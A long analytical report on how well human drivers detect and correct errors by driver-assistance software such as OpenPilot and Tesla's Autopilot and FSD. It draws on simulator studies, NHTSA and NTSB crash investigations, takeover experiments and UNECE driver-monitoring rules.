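OpenPilot is a reasonable test system because people use it on real roads and anyone can inspect its code, but it may behave differently in a simulator than on the road. In Chen and colleagues' runs, the software stopped detecting the vehicle ahead when it was about 2 metres away, and the car then accelerated into it. *Lao Siji* (2026) tested OpenPilot in computer reconstructions of real streets and found nearly the opposite problem. The planned speed fell towards zero once the software's own driving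 determined what the camera recorded next. Accident rates for one version in one simulator are therefore weak evidence of how often a customer's car would crash.

### Do the safeguards get in each other's way?

Chen and colleagues report that emergency braking can interfere with driver correction. With the combined fault, the driver alone prevented 69 percent of accidents, but the driver with emergency braking prevented only 50 to 52 percent. They attribute the drop to their simulation's priority order, in which emergency braking overrides the driver. If emergency braking activates while the car is heading for the lane line, the driver can no longer steer it back.

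This could well happen, but the results do not show that it did. Every combination of driver and emergency braking also included the command limiter, and the driver with only the limiter prevented just 38 percent. The drop therefore appears even without emergency braking, and adding emergency braking raised the figure by about 12 or 13 points. Isolating the effect of emergency braking would have required runs with the driver and emergency braking but no limiter.

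It is unclear why the limiter would do so much harm. The simulated driver intervened about as often with it as without it, braking in 59 percent of runs with the limiter and 64 percent without, and steering in 32.5 percent either way, so the interventions must have worked less well. The limiter may also have restricted the driver's braking and steering, since the paper describes it as checking every command before execution and does not mention an exemption for the driver. But if that were the only cause, the limiter should also have made the driver less effective against the other two faults, and it made no clear difference with those.

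In a real car, the limiter should not prevent the driver from taking over. OpenPilot's developer, comma.ai, states on the *Safety* page of its documentation that the driver must always be able to retake control immediately by pressing the brake pedal or the cancel button.

Drivers can also override real emergency braking. Under the car regulation from UNECE, the United Nations body that writes vehicle rules for many countries, they can do so at any time "through a conscious action", such as steering or pressing the accelerator to the floor. The rule for trucks and buses, published by EUR-Lex, has the same wording. In a car that follows these rules, the driver has priority over emergency braking, the reverse of the simulation, so the conflict Chen and colleagues describe should be rarer on the road, as long as drivers know how to override the brakes.

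Not all drivers will correct a misled car. UNECE's *Improving AEBS Reliability* (2025) records that France raised the problem of false emergency braking after a fatal crash in Paris and hundreds of reports to its market surveillance authority. The carmakers' association replied that pressing the accelerator is one way to suppress unwanted braking, but few participants in Paula and colleagues' study pressed it when their car braked for no reason. Germany and Japan have since proposed a group to revise the rule for cars, and UNECE's *AEBS* (2026) lists the proposal as approved.

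At 50 mph, emergency braking also begins before the simulated driver responds to the collision warning. The warning sounds when the time to collision is about 7 seconds, as calculated earlier, and the first stage of braking begins at 5.9 seconds. If the gap closes at a steady rate, the brakes come on 1.1 seconds after the warning, while the driver takes 2.5 seconds to respond. A driver who waits for the warning therefore adds little when emergency braking has good data. If the data is false, the warning may be late as well.

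### Why sideways errors are harder to correct

A car closing on a slower vehicle usually has tens of metres before it hits, but a car drifting sideways has less than a metre before it leaves its lane. If a car is doing 50 mph behind a vehicle doing 30 mph, the gap shrinks by 8.9 metres every second, so a 60-metre gap lasts 6.7 seconds. A car 1.85 metres wide in the middle of a 3.65-metre lane has 0.9 metres on each side.

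OpenPilot's command limits rule out the most violent swerves, but they still let a misled car leave its lane before most people would react. According to *Safety*, the car must not change its path too quickly for the driver to react safely, and the developer follows international standards that allow a sideways shift of 1 metre in 0.9 seconds of maximum steering. At that rate the car would cover the 0.9 metres in about 0.85 seconds. The practised drivers in the experiment by Mole and colleagues took 0.95 seconds on average to respond to a failure with a 2-second time budget.

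Manufacturers nonetheless rely on the driver to correct such errors. The OpenPilot page *Limitations* warns that "unexpected steering may occur", and Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations* warns that the car can suddenly swerve even when conditions seem normal.

The simulated driver faces a further handicap because its delay starts late. Suppose the car drifts with constant sideways acceleration. The driver's steering trigger is a distance of 0.5 metres from the line, so nothing happens until the car has covered 0.4 of its 0.9 metres. Distance grows with the square of time, so by then it has used √(0.4 ÷ 0.9), or two-thirds, of the time budget. The delay has to fit into the remaining third:

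delay < time budget ÷ 3

A driver with a 2.5-second delay can begin to steer before the line only if the drift takes more than 7.5 seconds. For a 1.0-second driver the limit is 3 seconds, which helps to explain why the fastest driver did so much better with steering faults. (An earlier lane departure warning would relax both limits.)

By this calculation, the simulated driver is slower than an attentive person. In a drift with a 5-second budget, a simulated driver with a 2.5-second delay would respond 5.8 seconds after the error began, when the car is already out of its lane. Even with a 1.0-second delay, the driver would take 4.3 seconds. Mole and colleagues' participants took about 2.9 seconds on average, because people can see a drift well before the car is half a metre from the line.

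The rule about following distance is just as late. At a closing speed of 8.9 metres per second, a car closes a gap of one 5-metre vehicle length in 0.56 seconds, so even a driver with a 1.0-second delay would react after the collision. The driver with a 2.5-second delay, braking at 5 metres per second squared, would need a trigger at a gap of about 30 metres to match the other vehicle's speed in time. Collision warnings can provide that trigger if they use good data. The simulated driver braked in 93 percent of distance-fault runs when emergency braking had its own sensor, but in only about 66 percent without emergency braking. A person watching the road does not depend on the car's estimate of the gap, so the 40 percent result may be too low for attentive drivers.

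The correction is also simpler when the car is closing on another vehicle, because any firm braking helps and braking too hard does not increase the risk of hitting the vehicle ahead. A steering correction has to be right in both direction and amount. Payre and colleagues found a similar contrast in their experiment, where drivers who took over steered less steadily than the automation but held a more even speed. Distraction seems to make sideways errors even harder to correct. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) cites an experiment by Louw and colleagues in which distracted drivers responded more slowly to silent lane-keeping failures and left their lane more often.

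A steering correction may also need more grip than the road has. Chen and colleagues repeated their runs on slippery roads with the driver, the limiter and emergency braking that used false data. When they cut friction by 75 percent, to roughly the level on ice, the share of steering accidents prevented fell from 47 to 18 percent. For distance faults, the share fell only from 51 to 43 percent, a drop that could be due to chance.

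If the driver does nothing, emergency braking with its own sensor can stop a car that is closing on another vehicle. In these simulations, no equivalent system with its own lane sensor was available to steer a drifting car back, so the only safeguards that could steer were the driver and the machine-learning controller.

### Corrections that create new hazards

The simulated driver responds to most signs of danger with an emergency stop. On a real highway, another car may be following. If both cars travel at the same speed and brake equally hard, the second avoids hitting the first only if it follows at a time gap at least as long as its driver's delay in braking. With the 2.5-second delay the study assumes, a driver following at a 2-second gap would hit the car in front.

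Chen and colleagues' results cannot show whether braking would lead to a collision from behind, because none of the six scenarios includes a vehicle close behind and neither accident category covers being hit from behind. Even without a fault, OpenPilot slowed from 21.7 to 9.6 metres per second within 4.7 seconds as it approached the vehicle ahead, and Chen and colleagues warn that such braking could cause rear-end collisions in dense traffic.

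After a car stops in a live lane, approaching vehicles can still hit it, and its driver must either pull away or get out beside fast traffic. Steering onto the shoulder is usually safer, but the simulated driver keeps the steering unchanged while braking. In a bend, keeping the steering unchanged could by itself take the car out of its lane if the automation was already steering wrongly.

The machine-learning controller is the clearest example of a correction that replaces one kind of accident with another. With a distance fault and no safeguards, 82.5 percent of runs ended in a forward collision and 17.5 percent in a lane departure. The controller reduced forward collisions to 1.7 percent, but lane departures rose to 65.8 percent. It had accurate sensor data throughout, so its own driving caused those lane departures.

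Drivers may also correct a car that is working properly. With no fault, OpenPilot came within half a metre of a lane line in four of the six scenarios, and within 7 centimetres in one. Each time, the simulated driver would have taken the wheel. The published accident figures with a driver cover only misled cars, where nearly every intervention is justified, so they do not measure how often the same rules would cause needless interventions in a year of ordinary driving.

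### What tests with real drivers can add

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that fixed rules may not reflect how people behave in an emergency, and they list more complex driver models and tests on actual vehicles as future work. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* cites a review that found that models based on accumulating evidence, like the braking model described earlier, are the most promising way to simulate takeovers. A driver simulated this way would sometimes react early, sometimes late and occasionally not at all.

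The simulation leaves out the last possibility, because its driver always acts once the trigger occurs. In *Do you trust me?*, people rode in a car that seemed to drive itself, while an experimenter secretly controlled it from the back seat. After a couple of hours on public roads, the car swerved suddenly to avoid a hazard, and most of them did not intervene. They were right not to, since the manoeuvre was correct, but a misled car's needless swerve could feel much the same from the driver's seat.

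If one driver in four did nothing and the rest behaved like the 2.5-second driver, the shares of accidents prevented would fall from 40 to 30 percent, from 48 to 36 percent and from 69 to 52 percent. One in four is only an illustration, though it is close to the proportion of drivers who hit the obstacle on the Swedish test track.

Recent experiments have put people in attacked vehicles, but mostly to answer other questions. *Impact of Cyber Threat Awareness on Driver Response* describes a test in which 50 people drove a medium heavy-duty vehicle on a road until an attack disrupted the instrument cluster. Drivers who did not know an attack was possible took 30.3 seconds on average to react. Those who had been warned took 16.1 seconds, and those who also had a simple procedure to follow took 7.5 seconds. All three averages are far above 2.5 seconds, but drivers had less reason to hurry because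 the vehicle was not heading for a collision. The results show how long people may take to decide that something strange requires a response, but they are probably a poor guide to how fast the same people would correct a swerve.

In *Enhance Human Driver Situation Awareness of Adversarial Attacks in Automated Driving Systems*, Li, Gao and colleagues measured takeovers during attacks in a simulator with conditional automation, and they report preliminary results on whether explanations from the car improve situation awareness. In *Behavioral, System, and Informational Cyberattacks*, Petkac found that drivers trained for attacks controlled the car more steadily than drivers given a placebo programme.

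The closest match to Chen and colleagues' steering fault is the virtual reality experiment with the undetected motorcyclist, in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*. The researchers said they were studying how people exercise control, not measuring collision avoidance. They also told participants beforehand that the system was still in development, might detect objects falsely and could cause a collision, so even a success rate would describe people who were expecting the car to fail.

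## How well do drivers supervise automation on public roads?

Drivers using automation on public roads often step in, usually because they want to drive differently rather than because the car has made a mistake. In the crashes that US investigators have examined most closely, the hazard was often visible for at least five seconds, yet most drivers braked or steered very late or not at all. These findings don't show what share of dangerous errors drivers catch.

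### How often drivers step in

Crash records leave out ordinary interventions, so researchers have to record them separately. For *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (2024), Schwager, Grimm and colleagues lent Porsche employees a car for a week of commuting and asked them to explain each intervention aloud into a phone. The 17 people whose data were usable drove 4,334 kilometres, mostly outside towns, and intervened 3,335 times, or once every 1.7 minutes.

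The car controlled only its speed (Level 1 automation), while the driver steered. It adjusted to speed limits, bends and the vehicle ahead, but did not respond to traffic lights or give way at junctions. The count includes small adjustments, such as raising the set speed with a lever, so it is much higher than a count of full takeovers would be.

| Reason for stepping in | Share of interventions (each driver weighted equally) |
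|---|---|
| Personal preference, such as a different speed | 53.7% |
| Traffic the system was not designed to handle | 27.7% |
| Wrong sensor or map data | 12.3% |
| Unintentional | 2.3% |
| Other or unknown | 3.7% |

Drivers often intervened because they preferred to go faster. Roughly a fifth of all interventions took the car above the speed limit on a straight road, which, if anything, made the drive less safe.

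Only the third row lists corrections in the ordinary sense, 386 in all, or about one every 14 minutes. Some of the errors were harmless, such as slowing for a vehicle parked at the roadside. About once an hour, the car failed to detect a vehicle ahead. Schwager and colleagues mention no crashes, which suggests these drivers coped well. But they had their hands on the wheel and knew the system and the route, and steering gave them a reason to watch the road. A Level 2 driver on an unfamiliar motorway has none of these advantages.

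### Why stepping in is not always a correction

Users of more capable systems also step in for many reasons. Nordhoff and De Winter (2023), in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation*, interviewed 103 users of Autopilot, Tesla's older driver assistance system, most of whom also used an early version of Full Self-Driving (FSD). Some stepped in because of clear errors by the car, such as erratic steering, moving towards traffic in the next lane and running red lights. Drivers also switched the system off for reasons that had little to do with safety, such as enjoying driving, being in a hurry, having an uncomfortable passenger or feeling embarrassed by how the car behaved in front of other people.

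Many drivers also took over because they expected the car to fail. This may be good supervision, since it avoids having to notice and correct a silent failure in very little time. But when a driver takes over before a difficult junction, neither the driver nor anyone who later reads the log finds out whether the car would have handled it.

We cannot tell from the interviews how common each reason is. Nordhoff and De Winter recruited people through online Tesla communities, and 91 percent of them were men and 30 percent engineers. Such enthusiasts may know the system's weaknesses better than most owners. They also described their own behaviour from memory and could not report errors they had never noticed.

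Recordings of everyday driving don't rely on drivers' memories, but they usually don't show why drivers took over. Schwager and colleagues describe one analysis of Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) data on 739 takeovers by eight Cadillac and eight Tesla drivers. The researchers could sort the takeovers only into broad groups (normal, braking, accelerating and evasive).

*Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (Fridman et al., MIT, 2019) concluded that Tesla owners largely kept their "functional vigilance", meaning their ability to notice and respond when Autopilot met a difficult situation. This is useful evidence that owners don't generally stop supervising. However, the analysis started from moments when Autopilot was switched off, so it would tend to miss occasions when a driver should have stepped in but didn't, and nothing bad happened.

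Intervention logs also don't record what would have happened if nobody had acted, and any estimate of how well drivers supervise depends heavily on that. If a fleet records 10,000 interventions and one crash, we can't tell from the log how many crashes the drivers prevented.

| Interventions that really prevented a crash | Crashes prevented | Share of potential crashes that drivers prevented |
|---|---|---|
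| All of them | 10,000 | 99.99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 50% |

The log is identical in all three cases. Researchers could narrow the range by replaying each intervention in a simulator without the driver's input, but the results would depend on how accurately the simulator reproduced the car and the surrounding traffic.

### Thousands of corrections and no collisions

Complaints to NHTSA, the US auto safety regulator, are an unusual record of drivers correcting a real error. In June 2026, NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) closed a four-year investigation of Teslas that slowed suddenly for no visible reason, known as phantom braking. After removing duplicates, the regulator counted reports for about 25,900 of the 695,000 vehicles covered by the investigation. Typically, a car at highway speed lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds. Drivers usually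 pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and NHTSA identified no collisions.

Few of Paula and colleagues' participants did the same in the simulator, but they had also received a false collision warning. According to NHTSA, phantom braking was separate from automatic emergency braking and its warnings, and drivers on a clear road could see that there was nothing to brake for. Some of these drivers had probably experienced phantom braking before.

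The absence of collisions does not prove that drivers prevented any. NHTSA also concluded that the braking did not close the gap to the vehicles behind enough to cause a crash, so many episodes might have ended harmlessly without a correction. People who complain about phantom braking have noticed it, so their reports can't show how many drivers did nothing. NHTSA closed the case because it saw little danger, but said this did not mean that no defect exists.

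### What drivers did before Autopilot crashes

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), the closing report of its Autopilot investigation, contains the most detailed official evidence on failed supervision. NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use and classified 211 of them as crashes in which the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, person or object in its path. These crashes killed 14 people.

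For 109 of these frontal crashes, investigators could measure how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard before impact.

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

So in more than half of the crashes, the driver had at least five seconds to react. On the Swedish test track, most drivers avoided an obstacle that appeared about three seconds ahead, although they were driving more slowly than many of the Teslas that crashed.

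Five seconds is not always enough to stop. A car doing 70 mph covers 156 metres in that time. If the driver takes 2.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared, the car will hit a stationary object at that distance at about 31 mph, having lost about 80 percent of its kinetic energy. Braking at 8 metres per second squared would stop it in time. NHTSA similarly notes that in the fastest events, prompt action could have made the crash less severe even if it could not have prevented it.

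Most drivers reacted late or not at all. In the 135 crashes where investigators could establish the driver's response, 82 percent of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all, and 78 percent steered that late or not at all. At least 60 percent, therefore, had neither braked nor steered by one second before impact.

Drivers have failed to correct Tesla's Autopilot in similar crashes several years apart. In 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot struck a tractor-trailer crossing the highway in Williston, Florida, and NHTSA found that the driver took no action to avoid it. Another Tesla on Autopilot hit a turning tractor-trailer in Warrenton, Virginia, in 2023. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to avoid it.

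According to NHTSA, the drivers were not engaged enough in driving, and Autopilot's warnings did too little to keep them engaged. The drivers had still met Tesla's own attention checks. The braking and steering figures fit NHTSA's explanation, but they would also fit if some drivers had seen the hazard and trusted the car, as happened on the test track.

The 82 percent covers only crashes, so it doesn't measure how often drivers fail to correct Autopilot. Suppose Autopilot misses 1,000 hazards. If drivers deal with 990 of them and hit ten, perhaps eight of the ten will have braked late. If drivers deal with only 500, perhaps 400 of the other 500 will have braked late. Late braking accounts for 80 percent of the crashes in both cases, because drivers who brake early mostly avoid crashing. For the same reason, late braking is presumably common in crashes without automation too, and NHTSA gives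 no equivalent figures for manual driving.

### When the driver switches off the steering by accident

In a second group of crashes, 111 of the 956 in the closing report, the driver appeared to have cancelled the automatic steering without realising it, while the speed control stayed on. Turning the wheel hard enough could cancel the steering. The car then kept its speed with nobody steering, and usually ran off the road.

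NHTSA studied 55 of these crashes in detail, and 43 happened less than five seconds after the override. A driver who has just touched the wheel may believe the car is still steering when it has stopped. To the driver, this is much like a silent failure, even though the system is working as designed.

NHTSA thought Autopilot's design made the mistake more likely. Autopilot resisted when drivers tried to adjust the steering, and switched off its automated steering if they persisted. The other manufacturers' systems that NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed automatically. Drivers who expect a small correction to switch the system off have a reason to leave small errors alone, so this design can discourage the supervision it depends on.

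Tesla issued a recall in December 2023 to strengthen Autopilot's controls on driver attention. NHTSA closed its investigation the following April, citing the recall, and on the same day began examining whether the remedy worked (NHTSA, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). By May, cars with the fix had been in at least 20 crashes, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). That number is hard to interpret without data on how far the updated cars had driven.

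### Did drivers of Full Self-Driving have time to act?

NHTSA has two further investigations of FSD, both of which appear to be still open in December 2026. They focus more on whether an attentive driver had a fair chance to intervene than on whether drivers were paying attention.

One investigation deals with poor visibility. FSD relies entirely on cameras, and it is supposed to detect when glare, fog or dust impairs them and alert the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, the system either failed to detect the problem or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla estimated that a later update might have affected three of the nine. NHTSA upgraded the investigation in March 2026, and the new phase covers about 3.2 million cars, according to Emirates 24/7's *US opens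 probe of fatal Tesla Model 3 crash into Texas home*. It focuses on whether FSD alerts the driver "with sufficient time to respond" (NHTSA, 2026).

In a July letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA added that the nine drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired the system, or that they were responsible for avoiding the hazard. A driver can see fog or glare through the windscreen, but can't see how much it has degraded the cameras' view. Even if the car has driven well through light mist, that gives the driver little indication of when worse conditions will make it fail.

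The other investigation, which began in October 2025, concerns traffic violations. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) listed 58 reports at the start, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) put the total at 80 reports by December. Most reports involved cars that ran red lights or entered oncoming lanes.

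At least some of the cars that crashed at red lights seem to have stopped properly and then set off again while the light was still red. This error is hard to supervise because the car has just responded correctly to the light, so the driver may relax. A car pulling away at an illustrative 2 metres per second squared travels 10 metres in 3.2 seconds. Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, so FSD probably got something about that junction wrong repeatedly. NHTSA understands that Tesla has since addressed the problem there.

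NHTSA noted that some drivers in the wrong-lane cases seemed to have had little warning or opportunity to intervene. It has asked Tesla to assess whether an attentive driver could have intervened adequately in each crash, and to supply a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation. If Tesla's answers become public, they could help distinguish drivers who failed to respond from those who didn't have time.

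### Fatal crashes reported in 2026

Emirates 24/7 reports that NHTSA has opened nearly 50 special investigations since 2016 into Tesla crashes where it suspected driver assistance was in use, and that about two dozen people died in those crashes. The cases that came to light in 2026 involve quite different failures.

*Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two crashes in October 2025 involving cars that had stopped. In Florida, a Model 3 was standing in the centre lane of a freeway one evening when a truck clipped it and pushed it into another truck. Later that month, a pickup ran into the back of a Model 3 that had stopped on an Arizona freeway just after 3 am. Both Tesla drivers died. Tesla reported to the regulator that driver assistance was verifiably on and that each car was doing 0 mph.

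The public version of the filings doesn't explain why the cars stopped, because Tesla redacted the account of each crash, the software version and the field describing where the system is meant to operate. The software may have made an error, or it may have stopped the car deliberately because the driver was not responding, in which case nobody could have corrected anything. The right correction would have been to drive on or pull over, but it is not publicly known whether either driver could.

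On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 in Katy, Texas, went straight on where a residential street ended, hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on (Fortune, 2026) and that he had passed out (The Next Web, *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*). The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major transport accidents in the United States, recovered the car's data. It found that the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (FSD) but then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100 percent (NTSB, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence*, 2026). The car was doing more than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit.

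The NTSB has not determined the probable cause of the Katy crash, although some news reports took the pedal data to mean that the driver caused it. The agency's findings are preliminary, and the data do not explain why the driver pressed the accelerator. Still, the data make the crash a poor example of a driver failing to correct the automation, because the dangerous speed came from the driver's own input.

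Other cases seem more like the familiar kind of failure. *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) reports on a crash in New Jersey that killed an 82-year-old. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes another Tesla that crossed to the opposite side of a highway and killed a man. Driver assistance was engaged in both crashes, according to Tesla's data. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) adds three from November, again with redacted records.

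A crash counted under driver assistance may involve a driver who had already taken over. For its visibility investigation, NHTSA asked Tesla to list any relevant crash in which FSD was on at any point in the 15 seconds before impact. That list would include crashes in which the driver took over 10 seconds before impact and then made a mistake, as well as crashes in which the driver never intervened.

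### Why miles per crash don't settle the matter

Crash rates per mile count uneventful trips as well as failures, but comparing them can mislead because people use driver assistance more on some roads than on others, and motorways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. Suppose there is one crash per 4 million miles on motorways and one per million miles in cities, with or without automation. If people used automation only on motorways and drove manually only in cities, automated driving would have a quarter of the crash rate of manual driving, even though automation made no difference to safety.

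| | Motorway miles | City miles | Crashes | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With driver assistance | 90 million | 10 million | 32.5 | 3.1 million |
| Manual driving | 30 million | 70 million | 77.5 | 1.3 million |

In this invented example, driver assistance makes no difference to safety on either kind of road, but it looks more than twice as safe overall. Differences in weather, car age and drivers can distort the comparison in the same way.

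Companies may also count crashes differently. Tesla's published rates have typically included only crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and NHTSA notes that airbags deploy in 18 percent of crashes reported to US police. Tesla may not learn of even a severe crash if the car has no mobile signal or the impact breaks its antenna. NHTSA found Autopilot crashes that Tesla's remote data had missed, and it warned in the visibility investigation that limits in Tesla's internal data could have led to under-reporting. The Office of Senator Markey (2026) cited a Reuters investigation in a June letter to the regulator and called Tesla's analysis of FSD's safety "weak and misleading".

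Even a perfect comparison would measure the car and driver together. In simplified form:

crashes per mile = dangerous errors per mile × share of errors the driver fails to correct

A car that makes one dangerous error every 100,000 miles, with a driver who misses 10 percent of such errors, crashes once per million miles. A car that makes one every 10,000 miles has the same crash rate if its driver misses only 1 percent, even though that driver is a far better supervisor. If software updates make errors rarer, the crash rate can fall while supervision gets worse, as we would expect from Bainbridge's argument about automation.

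To measure supervision directly, researchers would need to count all of the automation's dangerous errors, including those that drivers corrected and those that ended harmlessly without a correction. Manufacturers are best placed to do this because they hold the logs and video. Outsiders mostly see crash reports with important details redacted.

### Has a deliberate attack caused any of these crashes?

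None of these official documents attributes a crash to a deliberate attack on the automation. NHTSA sorted the 956 Autopilot crashes into categories such as frontal collisions, loss of grip and accidental overrides, with no category for attacks. Its FSD investigations concern ordinary glare, fog, dust, traffic lights and lane markings, and the NTSB's preliminary findings on the Katy crash do not mention interference with the car.

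This suggests that attacks have caused few if any of the crashes, but it doesn't rule them out. NHTSA could not determine what happened in 131 of the 956 crashes. An attack that misled a car about its lane could also leave much the same record as an accidental misreading, and drivers seldom suspect an attack. To tell the two apart, investigators would probably need evidence from outside the car's driving data, such as an altered road sign or traces of tampering.

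## What helps drivers notice errors sooner and correct them better?

Reminders can keep drivers' eyes on the road, and ten minutes of training makes people more likely to pull over when a car behaves abnormally. Drivers also respond somewhat earlier to a failure that triggers no warning when they share the steering with the car. These experiments are small, and none shows that an aid prevents a large share of crashes. Some displays raised trust in the car more clearly than they improved takeovers.

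Most aids help drivers with only one or two of the four steps in correcting an error: seeing the deviation, judging that it is an error, deciding to act, and steering or braking adequately.

### Keeping the driver's eyes on the road

Driver monitoring can help drivers notice errors. A camera estimates where the driver is looking, and a sensor in the steering wheel detects whether the driver is holding it. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which sets approval rules for driver assistance, requires cars to check both and counts looking at the dashboard as looking away.

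The regulation sets the latest moment for each response if the driver keeps looking away while the car is moving faster than 10 km/h. Carmakers may warn sooner.

| Time looking away | What the car must do by then | Distance covered at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | Ask the driver to look at the road | 181 m |
| 8 s | Repeat the request more strongly, with sound or vibration | 289 m |
| 13 s | Tell the driver to take back control immediately | 469 m |
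| 18 s | Treat the driver as unavailable and begin bringing the car to a stop | 650 m |

When a driver lets go of the wheel, the car must prompt them within 5 seconds to hold it again, or within 10 seconds if the camera confirms that they are watching the road.

These reminders come too late to help a driver correct a fast error. On the two bends in Mole and colleagues' calculations, the car would leave its lane in 1.6 to 2.7 seconds, before the first reminder is due. The reminders mainly help by making long glances away rarer, so the driver is more likely to be watching the road when an error begins.

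A driver can also pass the check without noticing much. Under the regulation, a glance at the road may count as renewed attention after only 0.2 seconds. Carmakers must address repeated short glances away, but UNECE lets them decide how.

The rules on keeping hands on the wheel have since loosened. GlobalAutoRegs (2024), a website that tracks vehicle regulations, lists an adopted amendment that lets some systems skip the request to hold the wheel. Robotics and Automation News (2025) reported that BMW was the first manufacturer in Germany to get a hands-off system approved under the regulation. Taking hands off the wheel delays steering corrections, and a camera cannot remove that delay. Paula and colleagues' participants needed 0.44 seconds to move their hands back, which is about half of an average practised driver's margin on the faster of the two bends.

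A second set of amendments, adopted in June 2026 according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*, strengthens driver monitoring but lets cars begin manoeuvres themselves on roads other than motorways. When experts discussed the draft in January, China's representative asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The chair of the drafting group replied that each stage added new uses and was not meant to fix safety problems, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026). Norway welcomed the better monitoring but worried that the new permissions brought driver assistance too close to full automation.

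GlobalAutoRegs lists two UN regulations from 2026 on warnings about driver inattention, *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* and *Driver Drowsiness and Attention Warning (DDAW) System*. Euro NCAP, the European programme that gives new cars safety ratings, also scores driver monitoring. A weak system lowers a car's score but does not keep the car off the market.

Reminders get drivers to watch the road but don't ensure that they intervene. On the Swedish test track, reminders kept nearly all drivers' eyes on the road, yet more than a quarter still hit the obstacle, mostly because they expected the car to deal with it. NHTSA likewise found that drivers in Autopilot crashes had passed Tesla's attention checks.

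UNECE acknowledges that driver monitoring is "currently not capable of directly assessing cognitive disengagement". The European Transport Safety Council, which campaigns for safer roads, also argues in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) that a driver can face the road while thinking about something else, and so lack the situation awareness to prevent a crash.

### Showing what the car sees and plans

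A display can help with the second step by showing what the software has detected, so that an attentive driver can spot what it has missed. *From Awareness to Intent*, from April 2026, tested this with 48 people in a moving simulator with driver assistance. A simulated head-up display drew information directly over the view of the road. Each driver used one of four versions:

- No added information.
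- Coloured boxes around the vehicles, pedestrians and traffic signs that the car had detected.
- A green line showing the car's planned path for the next 3 to 5 seconds, with a shaded area for its safety margin.
- Both the boxes and the path.

Each driver then faced six silent failures in city traffic. In three, the hazard was in plain view, such as a pedestrian crossing against a red light. In the other three, something hid the hazard at first, such as a parked vehicle in front of a pedestrian. The car gave no alert, but drivers could get a clue from the display, where the hazard had no box or the green line ran straight through it.

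Drivers took over in time in 186 failures and did not take over in 32. That makes 218 failures, although 48 drivers with six each should have produced 288. The displays made no statistically significant difference to the success rate. Compared with no added information, the boxes raised drivers' ratings of their own situation awareness by 0.6 points on a scale that ran up to 7. The planned path raised trust by 16 points, and the path with boxes raised it by 21. Individual trust ratings ranged from 0 to 91.

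The researchers still conclude that the displays helped indirectly. They split each display's effect on takeover success into the part explained by situation awareness and the rest. Positive numbers mean more success than with no added information.

| Display | Effect through awareness | Remaining effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.44 |
| Planned path | 0.33 | −0.34 | About 0 |
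| Both | 0.21 | −0.02 | 0.19 |

Only the three effects through awareness are statistically significant. But the total effect matters most to a driver, and for the planned path it is about zero. The boxes look more promising, though with only 12 drivers per display the estimate is very uncertain.

Another problem is that drivers rated their awareness after each failure, when they already knew whether they had caught the hazard. Someone who has just braked for a pedestrian will naturally report having understood the scene. Awareness may have helped drivers catch hazards, but catching them may also have raised the ratings.

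The driving conditions mattered far more than the displays. At night, the odds of taking over in time were about one-fifteenth of the daytime odds, and drivers had about a second less to spare when the hazard was hidden at first. Drivers also rated their awareness slightly lower at night, although the paper's discussion section states the opposite and describes a "night-time vigilance effect".

The study counted drivers as successful if they turned the wheel more than 10 degrees or pressed the brake more than a tenth of its travel. The simulation then paused, so the results do not show whether the drivers would have avoided the hazard.

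Drawing the planned path over the real road could help the driver of a misled car notice the error, though the study did not test this. The green line would visibly leave the actual lane, possibly a few seconds before the car did, so the driver could see the error even though the software had not detected it. A picture of the lane on the dashboard would not show this.

Explaining the car's behaviour has had mixed results. In *Effect of Explanatory Interfaces on Safety and Trust* (2026), a simulator study of conditional automation with 64 participants, an explanatory display did not significantly reduce takeover time. Li and colleagues, also studying conditional automation, compared drivers who did and did not receive explanations during different types of attack. In their preliminary results, the benefit of explanations appeared to vary by attack type, but they do not report in the abstract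 which attacks explanations helped with or by how much.

One possible reason is that drivers need different information in different attacks. In the survey by Zhang, Chen and Xiong, the information people wanted before taking over depended on whether the car had misread the lane or a stop sign. Drivers can see what to correct when the car veers, but when it is about to pass a stop sign, they may first need to know that it has missed the sign.

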